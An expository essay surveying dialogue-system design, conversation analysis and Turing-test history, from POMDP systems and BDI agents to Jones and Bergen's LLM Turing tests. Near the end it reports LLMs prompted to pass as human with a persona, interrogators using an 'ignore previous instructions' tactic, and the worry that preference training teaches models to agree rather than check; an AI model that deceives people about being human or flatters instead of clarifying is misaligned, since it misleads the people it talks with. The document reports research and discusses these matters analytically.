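To let the system choose actions from these probabilities, the designers define a reward. The system then looks for the policy, a rule for choosing an action in each belief state, that earns the most reward on average over the whole conversation. In one of Williams's examples, the system gets +10 for printing the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 for each question. With these numbers and a belief of 0.70 in Boston, printing the Boston ticket earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Asking again loses a point, but there is a 58% chance that the second report agrees with the first, which raises the ticket's value to about 6.9. If the reports disagree, the two cities are equally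 likely again and the system can keep asking. Averaged over both outcomes and including the lost point, asking again is worth about 4.4, so the system should ask. At a belief of 0.84, printing is worth 6.9 and another question only about 6.1, so it should print.

The policy "confirm once, then book" follows from the rewards and the error rate, without anyone writing it as a rule. With a better recognizer, the best policy would be to book sooner. This is an advantage over a flowchart, which by Williams's account might run to 100 pages and still cover only about a thousand situations.

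Real systems are too large for such direct calculation. With four slots and a thousand possible values for each, a caller could have any of 10¹² goals, and the unsimplified update would take on the order of 10⁴⁸ steps. Researchers therefore use approximations. One method groups together all the goals that the conversation has not yet distinguished. A voice dialer that recognizes "Jason" needs only two groups at first, people named Jason and everyone else, and it splits them further when it recognizes a surname. Another method restricts the program to asking about or acting on its most probable guess, which reduces thousands of possible actions to a handful.

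The program usually learns its policy with a simulated caller, because it needs far more practice than real callers would put up with. If the simulated caller is too simple, the policy may do well in training and badly with people. Rewards can also be unreliable. Young and colleagues note that callers asked whether they got what they wanted may say yes out of politeness, or no because they expected the impossible. Williams reports that practitioners tried different rewards until the resulting policy looked reasonable, so the policy still depended partly on the designers' judgment.

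In a live test on a Pittsburgh bus information line, two POMDP systems performed better than a hand-built one when speech recognition was poor. However, they represent a caller's goal only as a set of values for a form, so much of Cohen's criticism of slot filling also applies to them. They don't make inferences like the Toronto clerk's, who works out that a passenger asking about a train also needs to know the platform.

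Businesses also wanted guarantees that a learned policy could not give. A bank, for example, must always check a password before it moves money. Williams describes a solution in which a hand-written program lists the allowed actions at each turn and the learned policy picks the best of them. This enforced the rules and also made learning faster and more reliable, because the system no longer tried actions that any designer could have ruled out, such as confirming a city before asking for one.

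### Language models joined to written plans

LLMs removed the vocabulary problem that had hampered planners since the 1970s, and several groups have since used an LLM as the language interface to an older kind of reasoner. In *ChatBDI*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) combine an LLM with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents because, in their view, LLMs talk well but lack goals and intentions, while BDI agents have intentions but can't talk to people. The BDI agent decides what to do and the LLM handles the language.

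The agents that ChatBDI works with already exchange messages in a formal language called KQML, where each message has a speech act and some content. ChatBDI adds another agent as an interpreter. When a person types a request, the interpreter first asks the other agents for their current beliefs and other useful context. An LLM then identifies the speech act. "Please build me a house" would be *achieve*, a request to bring something about, while "How much do you charge?" would be *askOne*, a request for information. Next, the LLM translates the content into the closest formula that the receiving agent can act on. The interpreter passes the message on as if the person had written it in KQML, and the LLM translates the agent's reply into ordinary English.

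Gatti and colleagues tried this on an existing demonstration program in which an agent named Giacomo has a house built by auctioning the work to building companies. They added two plans so that Giacomo could accept a request from a person. A user could then ask him for a house, which set off the auction, or ask the companies directly about their prices. The interpreter can teach other agents to take part while they are running, without changing their source code. This is useful because many BDI programs already exist, but Gatti and colleagues warn that owners of sensitive systems should approve it first.

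ChatBDI is a prototype, and its developers describe their experiments as preliminary. They warn that the translations may be wrong and that a system needs safeguards for such cases. As with Eva's parser, mistakes here make the agent pursue the wrong goal.

One way to limit the damage is to restrict the commands an LLM can send to the rest of the system. Gatti and colleagues mention a robot whose LLM can produce only one command, to go to a place. They regard this as a limitation, but businesses often want such restrictions. Suppose a customer writes "I'd like my money back for the blue one". The LLM turns this into a fixed command to refund a particular item on a particular order. Ordinary code then checks the customer's identity, the purchase date and the refund policy, and makes the payment if the checks pass. The LLM tells the customer the result. Customers can't change the refund policy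 by persuading the LLM, because the LLM doesn't control it. The LLM can still pick the wrong item, so a careful designer has the program name the item and ask for confirmation before paying, as a POMDP system would if it were unsure.

Walker, Wagner and colleagues (2025) combine the two in a looser sense in *Conv-BDI*. They add a purpose and a set of guidelines to the BDI model, and argue that the extended model describes rule-based, statistical and LLM systems. In their example, a patient calls a healthcare assistant about test results. The assistant believes that the results are serious, and under one of its guidelines it may deliver sensitive news only when a person is involved. It therefore forms the intention to have the doctor tell the patient, and books an appointment.

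In many LLM systems the purpose and guidelines are sentences in the prompt, the written instructions that the LLM receives along with the conversation. Walker and colleagues also count the network's weights among its beliefs, and think that a fixed mapping from intentions to actions is no longer necessary or even desirable. That makes the framework a useful checklist for designers, but it gives up a guarantee that Cohen cared about, that a system will drop a goal only under certain conditions. Eva's code enforces those conditions. An LLM with the same goal in its prompt usually keeps to it, but nothing in the program makes it do so.

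### Siri and Agentforce

Siri began as a slot-filling system. In 2024 Apple promised a more capable version that would draw on the user's personal information, but it was delayed. Willison, in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes a Bloomberg report of a March 2025 staff meeting where a manager said the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. According to Reece's (2025) summary of an August Bloomberg report on another meeting, Apple had tried to combine the existing commands with new LLM-based functions, but the hybrid had not worked well and a single new architecture would replace it.

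Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had described the change more gently in June. He told TechRadar that there had been two versions of the architecture and that the first had been working (*This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*). The second was "a deeper end-to-end architecture", a phrase quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features*. In June 2026 Apple presented the result, which MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026) calls a ground-up rebuild, and released it to the public that September with iOS 27.

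Apple's trouble with Siri is evidence against combining the approaches by keeping two complete systems side by side. Something then has to decide which system gets each request, and many requests need both. "Remind me to leave in time for the flight in my mother's email" needs an LLM to find and understand the email and a command to set the reminder. I suspect the trouble came from splitting requests between the two systems, though Apple's public statements are too general to settle it. The new Siri must still combine the two approaches in a narrower sense, since ordinary code sets the reminder no matter what interprets the request.

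Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has added fixed rules to a product built on LLMs. The product, Agentforce, launched in 2024 and lets companies build customer service agents. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce was relying more on fixed rules because LLMs had proved less dependable than it had hoped. One customer, the home security company Vivint, had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this with a rule that triggers the survey automatically. Salesforce has also introduced a scripting language, Agent Script, in which companies can write if-then conditions and fixed steps alongside instructions in plain English.

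Sending a survey after every conversation takes no judgment, so a rule does it more reliably than an LLM. The LLM still conducts the conversation, where rules were always weakest. Vivint's case therefore supports combining rules with an LLM when designers can say in advance which steps must never vary, much as Wilks and Catizone thought a medical adviser should be more predictable than a companion. But it is a single anecdote about a simple task, and it does not show how far the method extends. Somebody also has to think of each new rule, and a company that keeps adding them may eventually have to maintain something like the 100 pages of flowcharts that Williams hoped to replace.

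## Critics who hold that both sides misdescribe conversation

A third group of researchers doubts that a planner and a set of patterns each capture part of how conversation works, which they would have to do for combining them to make sense. In these researchers' view, conversation is something people do together, while the theory-driven side looks for it in each speaker's private plans and the performance-driven side looks for it in stored links between one remark and the next. They hold that speakers settle what a remark means as they go along, and that a designer should start by studying how speakers do this.

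### Turn-taking and repair

Around 1970 a few American sociologists began to study tape recordings of ordinary talk, transcribing them in enough detail to time silences to a tenth of a second. Their field became known as conversation analysis. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974) tried to explain how people speak one at a time, with hardly any gap between speakers, when nobody has fixed the order or length of turns. They proposed a short set of rules that assign only the next turn. The current speaker may pick the next speaker, for example by asking somebody a question. Otherwise anyone may start, and if nobody does, the current speaker may carry on.

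These rules give people a reason to listen, since anyone who wants to speak has to find out whether the current speaker has picked someone else. They also expose misunderstandings. People normally treat a turn as a response to the one before it, so a reply shows how its speaker understood the previous remark, and the previous speaker can object.

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks print a good example in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). Annie asks which ones are closed and which ones are open. Zebrach says "Most of 'em" and points, saying "This, this, this". Annie says she means the roads, not the shelters, and Zebrach says "Oh".

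Zebrach's answer made sense as a reply to a question about shelters, and Annie couldn't have known that her question had been misunderstood until she heard it. A plan theorist can fairly point out that she then had to infer what Zebrach thought she had asked, which is an inference about beliefs. But she could make that inference afterward, from clear evidence, and the repair took only two short turns.

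Schegloff and his colleagues speak of "repair" rather than "correction" because people often repair talk that contains no mistake, as when a speaker breaks off "the bell" to say "the doorbell". Speakers mostly repair their own talk, usually before their turn is over. When listeners start the repair, they normally do so in the next turn, with something like "Huh?", "Who?" or "You mean...?", and leave the speaker to complete it.

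The psychologist Herbert Clark built his theory of common ground on observations of this kind. As İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) summarize it in *Dialogue is the Plan*, something becomes common ground only when one person has presented it and the other has given enough evidence of taking it in, so nobody can add to it by private inference. Clark and Susan Brennan also proposed that people try to minimize their joint effort rather than their individual effort. A speaker can therefore be vague when the listener shares enough background and can easily ask for clarification. Annie's question was vague, but a more careful one might have taken longer than the repair did.

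Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested these ideas outside English in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. In 48.5 hours of informal conversation across 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language, they found 2,053 cases in which someone signaled trouble with what another person had just said, about one every 1.4 minutes. Every language had the same three kinds of signal: an open one like "Huh?", a request for a particular piece like "Who?", and a guess for the speaker to confirm, like "She had a boy?"

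An open signal such as "Huh?" is the least work for the listener, but people chose the most specific signal they could. The researchers estimated that the chance of an open signal was 39% in good conditions and 76% to 78% when there was noise, when people talked over each other, or when the listener was busy. This fits Clark and Brennan's principle, because a specific signal leaves the speaker less to repeat. But the recordings were of families and friends, and people may well be less helpful to a stranger or a machine.

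### The photocopier that could not hear

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) applied conversation analysis to people using a large photocopier with a computerized help system. Her thesis at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, *Plans and Situated Actions*, became a book in 1987. Users described their job on the photocopier's screen, and the help system chose a procedure and displayed the instructions for each step. The machine's sensors could detect a few things, such as paper going into the document handler. Suchman recorded what users said and did, and her transcripts had separate columns for what the machine could detect and what it could not.

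In one session, two users wanted four copies of a three-page document. The instructions on the screen were to place all their originals in the handler, but they put in only the first page because older copiers took one page at a time. The sensors registered paper, the screen moved on to the next instruction, and the machine made four copies of page one. One user asked, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the screen, which showed that the copies had been made. She took that as a yes and replaced page one with page two. The machine needed an empty handler to finish the first job, but its sensors detected only that the handler held a document. The screen therefore showed an instruction to remove the originals, which she thought she had just done, and she and the machine each waited for the other to act.

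The users had applied the habits of human conversation. When a person gives you the next instruction, they imply that you carried out the last one properly. Suchman found that new users also took silence to mean they hadn't finished, and could not tell whether a repeated instruction meant "do it again" or "you did it wrong".

Suchman drew a much broader conclusion, that plans do not control action. People make plans in advance and use them afterward to explain themselves, but while acting they respond to whatever they meet. She illustrated this with a contrast between two navigators that goes back to the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it. The Trukese navigator of the Pacific sets off toward an island and steers by wind, waves and stars, and can point to the island at any moment but cannot describe the course. Suchman thought all purposeful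 action was fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. In the 1987 book she compares a plan to a map, which nobody would say controls a traveler's movements. Svein (2023) quotes the passage in *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*.

Suchman argued against Allen, Cohen and Perrault with an exchange recorded in a small office by the linguist John Gumperz. One secretary asks another, "Are you going to be here for ten minutes?" The other replies, "Go ahead and take your break." A definition of requesting covers what all requests have in common, but it contains nothing about breaks. A designer could add a rule for secretaries who ask about each other's plans around break time, but that rule would be useless anywhere else. Suchman also did not think anyone could list the background knowledge that such inferences need. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had asked his students to write down everything the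 parties to a simple conversation had understood. The more precise he asked them to be, the longer the task became, because each explanation needed explaining, and they gave up.

She thought the performance-driven side did no better. She observed that Weizenbaum carefully denied that ELIZA was intelligent but still described what it did as conversation, even though its replies hid misunderstandings instead of revealing them so that they could be repaired.

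Suchman's photocopier study is strong evidence that a machine needs some way to discover that it has misunderstood, but weaker evidence against plans. The copier could not hear the question that would have exposed the mistake, and a person with only its sensors would have been stuck too. Later planners such as Eva plan during the conversation and ask when they are unsure, so they are closer to Suchman's second navigator than the copier was. Suchman was right that nobody would manage to write down all the background knowledge, but LLMs have acquired a great deal of it from text, and a 2026 LLM would have no trouble with the two secretaries.

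### Winograd's change of mind

Terry Winograd, whose SHRDLU had been a showpiece of theory-driven work, came to share these doubts. He encountered the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of AI and met the Chilean philosopher Fernando Flores, and in 1986 he and Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. Dreyfus was also on Suchman's thesis committee, and she thanked Winograd for their discussions.

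The blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017) reproduces the central claim of Winograd and Flores's book, that the prevailing theories of computing misinterpreted human thought and language by treating knowledge as the manipulation of facts and communication as the transfer of information. *The Language-Action Perspective* (2006), a post on another blog, quotes a magazine's summary of their case against AI, which holds that experts act within commitments people make to one another in conversation, so machines that process symbols without regard to context cannot become experts. That prediction has held up badly, since LLMs now do expert work in many fields and choose each word in light of everything said so far. The point about commitment has held up better, since an LLM is not accountable for the promises it makes.

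*A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes the Coordinator, an office messaging system of the kind Winograd now favored. To ask for something, a user chose "Request" from a menu, wrote the message in ordinary words, and could add due dates for the reply and the result. The recipient's menu then offered a promise, a refusal or a counter-offer. After promising, the recipient could report that the job was done, but the conversation ended successfully only when the requester declared the result satisfactory. The program did not try to interpret the text of a message, so two people who often had lunch together could use "Noon?" as a complete request.

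The menus came from speech act theory, which the Toronto group had also used. The Toronto group defined a request by what the speaker and hearer believe and want. In The Coordinator, a request is a public move that determines which moves the other party can make next. Winograd stressed that his diagram of those moves was not a model of anyone's mental state, and he compared it to a dance. The program avoids the hard task of working out what people think, but only because people do all the understanding. It shows that a computer can help with a conversation without a model of beliefs, but leaves open whether a computer could take part in one without such a model.

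### Cooperation without common ground

Wallis (2021) returned to that problem in *Mind Reading at Work* and proposed an approach that rejects symbolic common ground as well as planning. He starts from conversation analysis. A customer asks "Do you sell stamps?" and the shopkeeper says "First or second class?" This doesn't answer the question, but the customer immediately sees why the shopkeeper asks. If the customer asks for a "sixth class stamp", the shopkeeper says "Sorry?", and the customer has to put things right or seem odd. People work hard to make sense of each other, and they push back, politely at first, when they can't.

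Wallis thinks a program can rely on this. He would give it a library of procedures, each labeled with the goal it achieves. Suppose a caller says only "Pepperoni, peppers, no olives". The program finds the procedure whose slots best fit those words, which is labeled "order a pizza", and replies "You want to order a pizza. Great!" It seems to have read the caller's mind, but it has only matched some words and used a label. The caller may be thinking of a pizza while the program has the specifications for a process, and Wallis sees no need for a shared model. If the program guesses wrong, the caller will object.

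He admits that many people will find this underwhelming. The design is slot filling with labels, and because someone had to write those labels as explicit statements of goals, he has kept a little of the theory he rejects. He reports no trials, and says the challenge is for the program to recognize when a caller is objecting. The design would probably work well for pizza orders, but it would not produce the Toronto clerk's "Platform 6" unless someone had written a procedure for passengers who need a platform.

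His argument also assumes that a misunderstanding will show, and sometimes it doesn't.

### Two agents and a meeting at 2 PM

İnan and colleagues describe two AI agents arranging a meeting. One writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and the other replies "Confirmed". Each has wrongly assumed that they are in the same time zone. Neither has written anything odd enough to object to, so the repair Wallis relies on never starts. Zebrach's answer revealed the mistake, but "Confirmed" fits either time zone. If the second agent had replied "2 PM Chicago time, confirmed", the first could have seen the problem.

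İnan and colleagues criticize a common way of building LLM agents, which treats dialogue as an interface to planning. The agent plans privately and uses language to give instructions and report results. When it goes wrong, it usually gets feedback from its tools rather than from the person it is working for. İnan and colleagues argue that dialogue should be part of the planning, because people's goals are seldom clear enough to plan from at the start. They propose that an agent should be able to ask for clarification as one of its actions, and should do so whenever its uncertainty about the other party's intent passes some threshold. Its memory should separate what it has inferred from what both parties have accepted. They would also change evaluations, so that if an agent books the wrong flight, testers check whether it confirmed what the customer wanted as well as whether it used the booking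 tool correctly.

Much of this comes from the theory-driven side, as İnan and colleagues acknowledge. Larsson and Traum's information state already separated private from shared beliefs, and the POMDP systems already weighed asking against acting. İnan and colleagues are therefore much friendlier to plans than Suchman was, though they object to plans that one party makes alone.

The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and it assumes that everyone is cooperating, which leaves out haggling and deception. The proposed threshold would not obviously have saved the meeting. Both agents took the time zone for granted, so neither was uncertain and neither had a reason to ask. Restating what each had understood would have worked better. So would a message format that required a time zone, but İnan and colleagues object that such formats cover only the ambiguities their designers foresaw.

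### How far the replies go

Plan theorists deny that their approach is limited to private intentions. In 1991 Cohen and Levesque extended their logic of persistent goals to teams. In this logic, a member who privately concludes that the team's goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant must try to let the others know before stopping. This requirement explains much of the talk between people working together. Others extended the BDI model in similar ways, though according to İnan and colleagues, builders of modern agents seldom use these extensions.

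The reply refutes the charge that plan theory can describe only solitary agents. But Suchman had already objected, in 1985, that extending the planning model to several agents keeps the individual actor at its center and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Cohen and Levesque do build the team's goal out of what each member believes and wants. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a joint commitment is more than those individual beliefs and wants, and philosophers disagree about that. The theory also has a clearer, practical gap. Its logic specifies what an agent should do when it discovers a problem, but both agents in the 2 PM example would mistakenly believe that they shared a goal and had nothing to report.

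Defenders of learned systems reply that the practices of conversation show up in transcripts, so a network trained to predict the next turn can learn them. Conversation analysis supports this. Sacks and colleagues pointed out that when a turn shows the other party how its speaker understood the last one, the researcher can see it too. They found their rules by studying recordings, and a program could find the same regularities. The signals for starting a repair are also few and simple.

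How well this works depends on the text. LLMs learn mostly from writing, where repair may work differently. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, people on that site often start a repair that nobody completes. A plain transcript of Annie's conversation would also leave out the pointing that showed her what had gone wrong. Later training also matters, because people who rate single replies may prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question. İnan and colleagues suspect that training on such preferences teaches a model to agree rather than to check. An LLM can write "Do you mean the shelters or the roads?", but it also has to recognize when to write it. İnan and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4, now an old model, produced 60% fewer correct disambiguations than people.

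## Whether convincing conversation shows understanding

Weizenbaum held that ELIZA could keep a conversation going without understanding any of it. If he was right, a program can meet the performance-driven standard of talking well with people and still lack the understanding that the theory-driven side was trying to build. The usual test is whether people can tell a program from a human by talking to it. Experimenters have run such tests for more than fifty years, and programs have passed several times, including one that chose its replies at random.

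### Turing's argument

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to be worth discussing, with a game. In the version now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and then says which is which. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter from Colby's project, points out that Turing first described a different game, in which a man pretends to be a woman and the interrogator has to identify the real woman. A machine then takes the man's place. If interrogators are wrong as often as before, the machine has imitated a woman as well as the man did.

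Turing defended the imitation game by arguing that we can't observe other people's thoughts, so we credit them with thinking because of what they say and do. He saw no good reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard. Shieber stresses in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that this makes passing sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, because a machine that fails might be intelligent in a way that doesn't resemble a person.

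Turing also responded to the suspicion that a machine might only be reciting. He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet writer why the poem says "a summer's day", and whether "a spring day" would do as well. Teachers use such oral examinations to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". The argument therefore depends on interrogators asking follow-up questions. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) goes further, taking Turing's criterion to be total indistinguishability in everything a person can do and calling a test of only part of this a "toy".

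Turing predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. As Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?*, this was a forecast separate from the test's pass mark, though people often confuse the two.

### Psychiatrists and PARRY

Colby's group may have been the first to run a controlled experiment modeled on Turing's test. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype. A member of the group corrected the psychiatrists' typing errors before PARRY received them, since a misspelling could disrupt its responses. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and asked which was the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They also wrote to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery,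 in case computer scientists were better at recognizing a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

Popular accounts often have the psychiatrists choosing correctly 48% of the time. In Colby and Hilf's report that is the computer scientists' figure, and the psychiatrists scored 51%. Both look like coin-tossing, but the samples were small. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p in a sample of n is

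> p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the psychiatrists, this formula gives 0.51 ± 0.15, or roughly 36% to 67%. It gives 36% to 60% for the computer scientists and 40% to 59% for both groups together. The experiment therefore can't rule out that psychiatrists in general would spot the program two times out of three. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every judgment as independent. The judges all read from the same small set of interviews, which involved only three patients, one of them interviewed six times. If that patient happened to type like a machine, many judges would have gone wrong for the same reason.

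Colby's group had better evidence than this that the test was weak. It sent 200 more psychiatrists transcripts that paired an interview with a patient and one with the version of PARRY that picked its replies at random. Of the 69 who replied, 34 correctly identified the computer, no better than with the real PARRY. Yet the random version stood out clearly in the ratings for thought disorder. *Validation* sensibly concludes that a test is too easy if a random program can pass it.

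Judges could notice that something was wrong and still fail to identify the computer, because they had to decide whether illness or a program had produced a bizarre answer, and few psychiatrists in the early 1970s had any idea how a program would go wrong. One of the original interviewers, who did not know that a program was involved, asked "How do you mean?" and PARRY replied "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense. The psychiatrist remarked that the question hadn't worked too well. When PARRY avoided a question about the underworld by asking one of its own, he took this for the evasiveness he had often met in paranoid patients, so much of what made PARRY convincing came from his own interpretation.

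Colby and Hilf said that their 1971 model would fail if judges who knew both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves. The group later ran a live test and published it in 1979, but the judges were psychiatrists, not experts in both fields. According to Colby's account, as summarized in Rapp's *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test* (1990), ten psychiatrists interviewed a patient and PARRY over a terminal for 30 to 60 minutes each, some days apart, and five correctly identified PARRY.

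This was a harder test than reading transcripts, and PARRY did well on it, but ten judges are too few to show much. The 95% interval for five correct identifications out of ten runs from about 19% to 81%. If psychiatrists could identify PARRY 70% of the time, a group of ten would still get five or fewer right in about one experiment in seven. PARRY also still had the advantage of playing a paranoid patient.

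### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, founded his prize to get programs to compete at Turing's game. A committee headed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that included Weizenbaum planned the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. The committee knew that no program of the day could pass an unrestricted test, so it limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges were members of the public with no special knowledge of computers. Each talked with six programs and two people, ranked all eight from least to most human, and drew a line where they thought the people began.

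On average, the judges ranked both people above every program. The best program, by Joseph Weintraub, won $1,500. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges classified it as human. Colby's own entry, which discussed troubled relationships, fooled two judges. Three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, was a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about him.

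Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, thought Weintraub deserved to win because he had found a loophole. Weintraub's program relied on ELIZA's methods and often produced nonsense. This would have counted against a program that claimed to discuss wine, but it was acceptable from one that offered whimsy. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse". Weizenbaum had mocked the same move in 1974 by announcing a model of an autistic patient that never answered and could run on a typewriter without a computer. His idea of autism was crude, but the joke shows how a role can excuse a program from having to respond.

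The rule against trickery also kept judges from using methods that could expose a program. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times. The rules forbade both. The referees also could not say exactly what a natural question was. Someone proposed allowing anything one might ask a stranger on an airplane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether there were many marmosets in the Washington zoo, but probably not whether there were many marmosets in Washington.

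Robert Epstein, who organized the contest, defended the results. Shieber had pointed out that only two people took part and judges were told to expect at least two, so a judge who mistook a person for a program also had to mistake a program for a person. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the real people. The second point is a good one, since no instruction required that ranking. Shieber attributed it to PARRY's finesse, which explains the judges' behavior, but he thereby conceded that the program fooled them. Dennett defended the prize more modestly, expecting it to teach people something about social psychology but little about AI for a long time.

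Shieber's larger objection was that an annual prize is the wrong way to pursue a distant goal. He compared the annual prize with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team led by Paul MacCready won in 1977. The Kremer Prize worked because the necessary science already existed and somebody had to put it together. Shieber then imagined a yearly prize for human flight in 1492, won the first time by a man with springs on his shoes. Everyone else would then build bigger springs, because nobody could invent the airfoil in a year.

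The later history of the prize supports his view. Its winners were mostly hand-written pattern programs such as A.L.I.C.E. and Mitsuku, or mixtures of scripts and patterns like CONVERSE, and the methods behind LLMs came from elsewhere. He was less accurate about where they would come from. He doubted that limited tests, such as those for speech recognition, would guide science any better than the prize did, because people would also win them with engineering tricks. Perplexity was one of the measures he had in mind, and reducing it eventually produced programs that could pass for human without relying on a whimsical topic.

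### Large language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, returned to the game with two people and a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they reported two experiments, one with 126 students at their university and the other with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added a third experiment with a longer time limit.

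Each interrogator typed to a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, knowing that one was human and the other was not, and then chose the human. The machine was GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o or a version of ELIZA. Every LLM received instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with recent news and other background. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators were really trying, because those who were would be able to identify it.

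The results cover 1,023 five-minute games and 396 fifteen-minute games. Each figure is the percentage of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human, so 50% means interrogators did no better than chance.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59 |
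| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | not tested |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it competed against, winning 185 of 254 games (95% interval about 67% to 78%). The samples are large enough to make this a firm result. LLaMa with the persona did about as well as the humans.

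Half of these five-minute games contained eight messages or fewer. In the third experiment Jones and Bergen made every game last fifteen minutes, and the typical conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Its advantage over the humans was barely statistically significant. Because GPT-5 had not played the shorter games, its lower score does not show that the extra time helped the interrogators. LLaMa and ELIZA are a fairer comparison because both had played the shorter games against people from Prolific. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but both were in the same direction, and interrogators in the shorter games had also done better against LLaMa when they took longer. The machines might well win even less often in hour-long games, but Jones and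 Bergen have not tried that.

Earlier three-party experiments had the opposite result. In the ones Jones and Bergen cite, which used older LLMs, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. A particularly strict experiment tried to follow Turing's instructions exactly and set no time limit, and nearly every interrogator correctly identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine. This is compatible with the San Diego results, because GPT-4 Turbo was an older model and even GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona. The strict experiment is good evidence that an LLM can fail badly under close questioning, but not that the LLMs that passed in San Diego would have failed under the same rules, because nobody has tested them that way.

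The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing the network's weights, so whatever the model knew or understood was the same in both conditions. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that an LLM without any would fail trivially by admitting what it was. This is a fair defense of the claim that the models passed, but it also means that the score depends heavily on knowing what interrogators expect a person to sound like. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take.

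### ELIZA's tie with GPT-4o

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5, when given no persona, did significantly better than ELIZA. Yet GPT-4o can summarize a contract or explain a joke, and ELIZA can do neither, so the win rate does not measure understanding.

The interrogators' reasons explain the tie. Some judged ELIZA human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. They had formed their idea of AI from helpful, well-informed chatbots, and ELIZA, which answers questions with questions and gives no information, did not fit it. In 1991 a judge took Cynthia Clay for a machine because she knew too much. By 2025 a partner's knowledge had become one of the more reliable clues, and interrogators who judged a partner human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right.

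Jones and Bergen therefore describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, meaning how well a partner matches the interrogator's idea of people and differs from their idea of machines. Ignorance and spelling mistakes can help a partner seem human. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, written long before LLMs, treated programs like ELIZA as research into how to produce illusions in people, and cited critics who thought the game tested cultural similarity. The San Diego students' results fit the idea that cultural similarity matters. They were harder to fool than the people from Prolific, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or where to eat lunch.

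The test still has some value despite the tie. Turing offered passing as a sufficient condition, so GPT-4o's low score was not evidence that it understood little. These games also exposed ELIZA at all three attempts, whereas Colby's transcripts could not expose a random program. Jones and Bergen argue that a model may lose for superficial reasons but can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. They are mostly right about conversation, since a program that ignored what people typed could not have won 73% of the time.

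The study is weaker evidence of understanding, because the interrogators seldom probed for it. In 61% of the games they made small talk, asking about the other party's day or job, and in half they asked about feelings, opinions and experiences. Only 12% of the games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Small talk is easy for a machine whose training text is full of people describing their days. The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions. Jones and Bergen can't say whether these tactics worked or whether sharper people used them, but the result is consistent with Weintraub's earlier advice to type gibberish.

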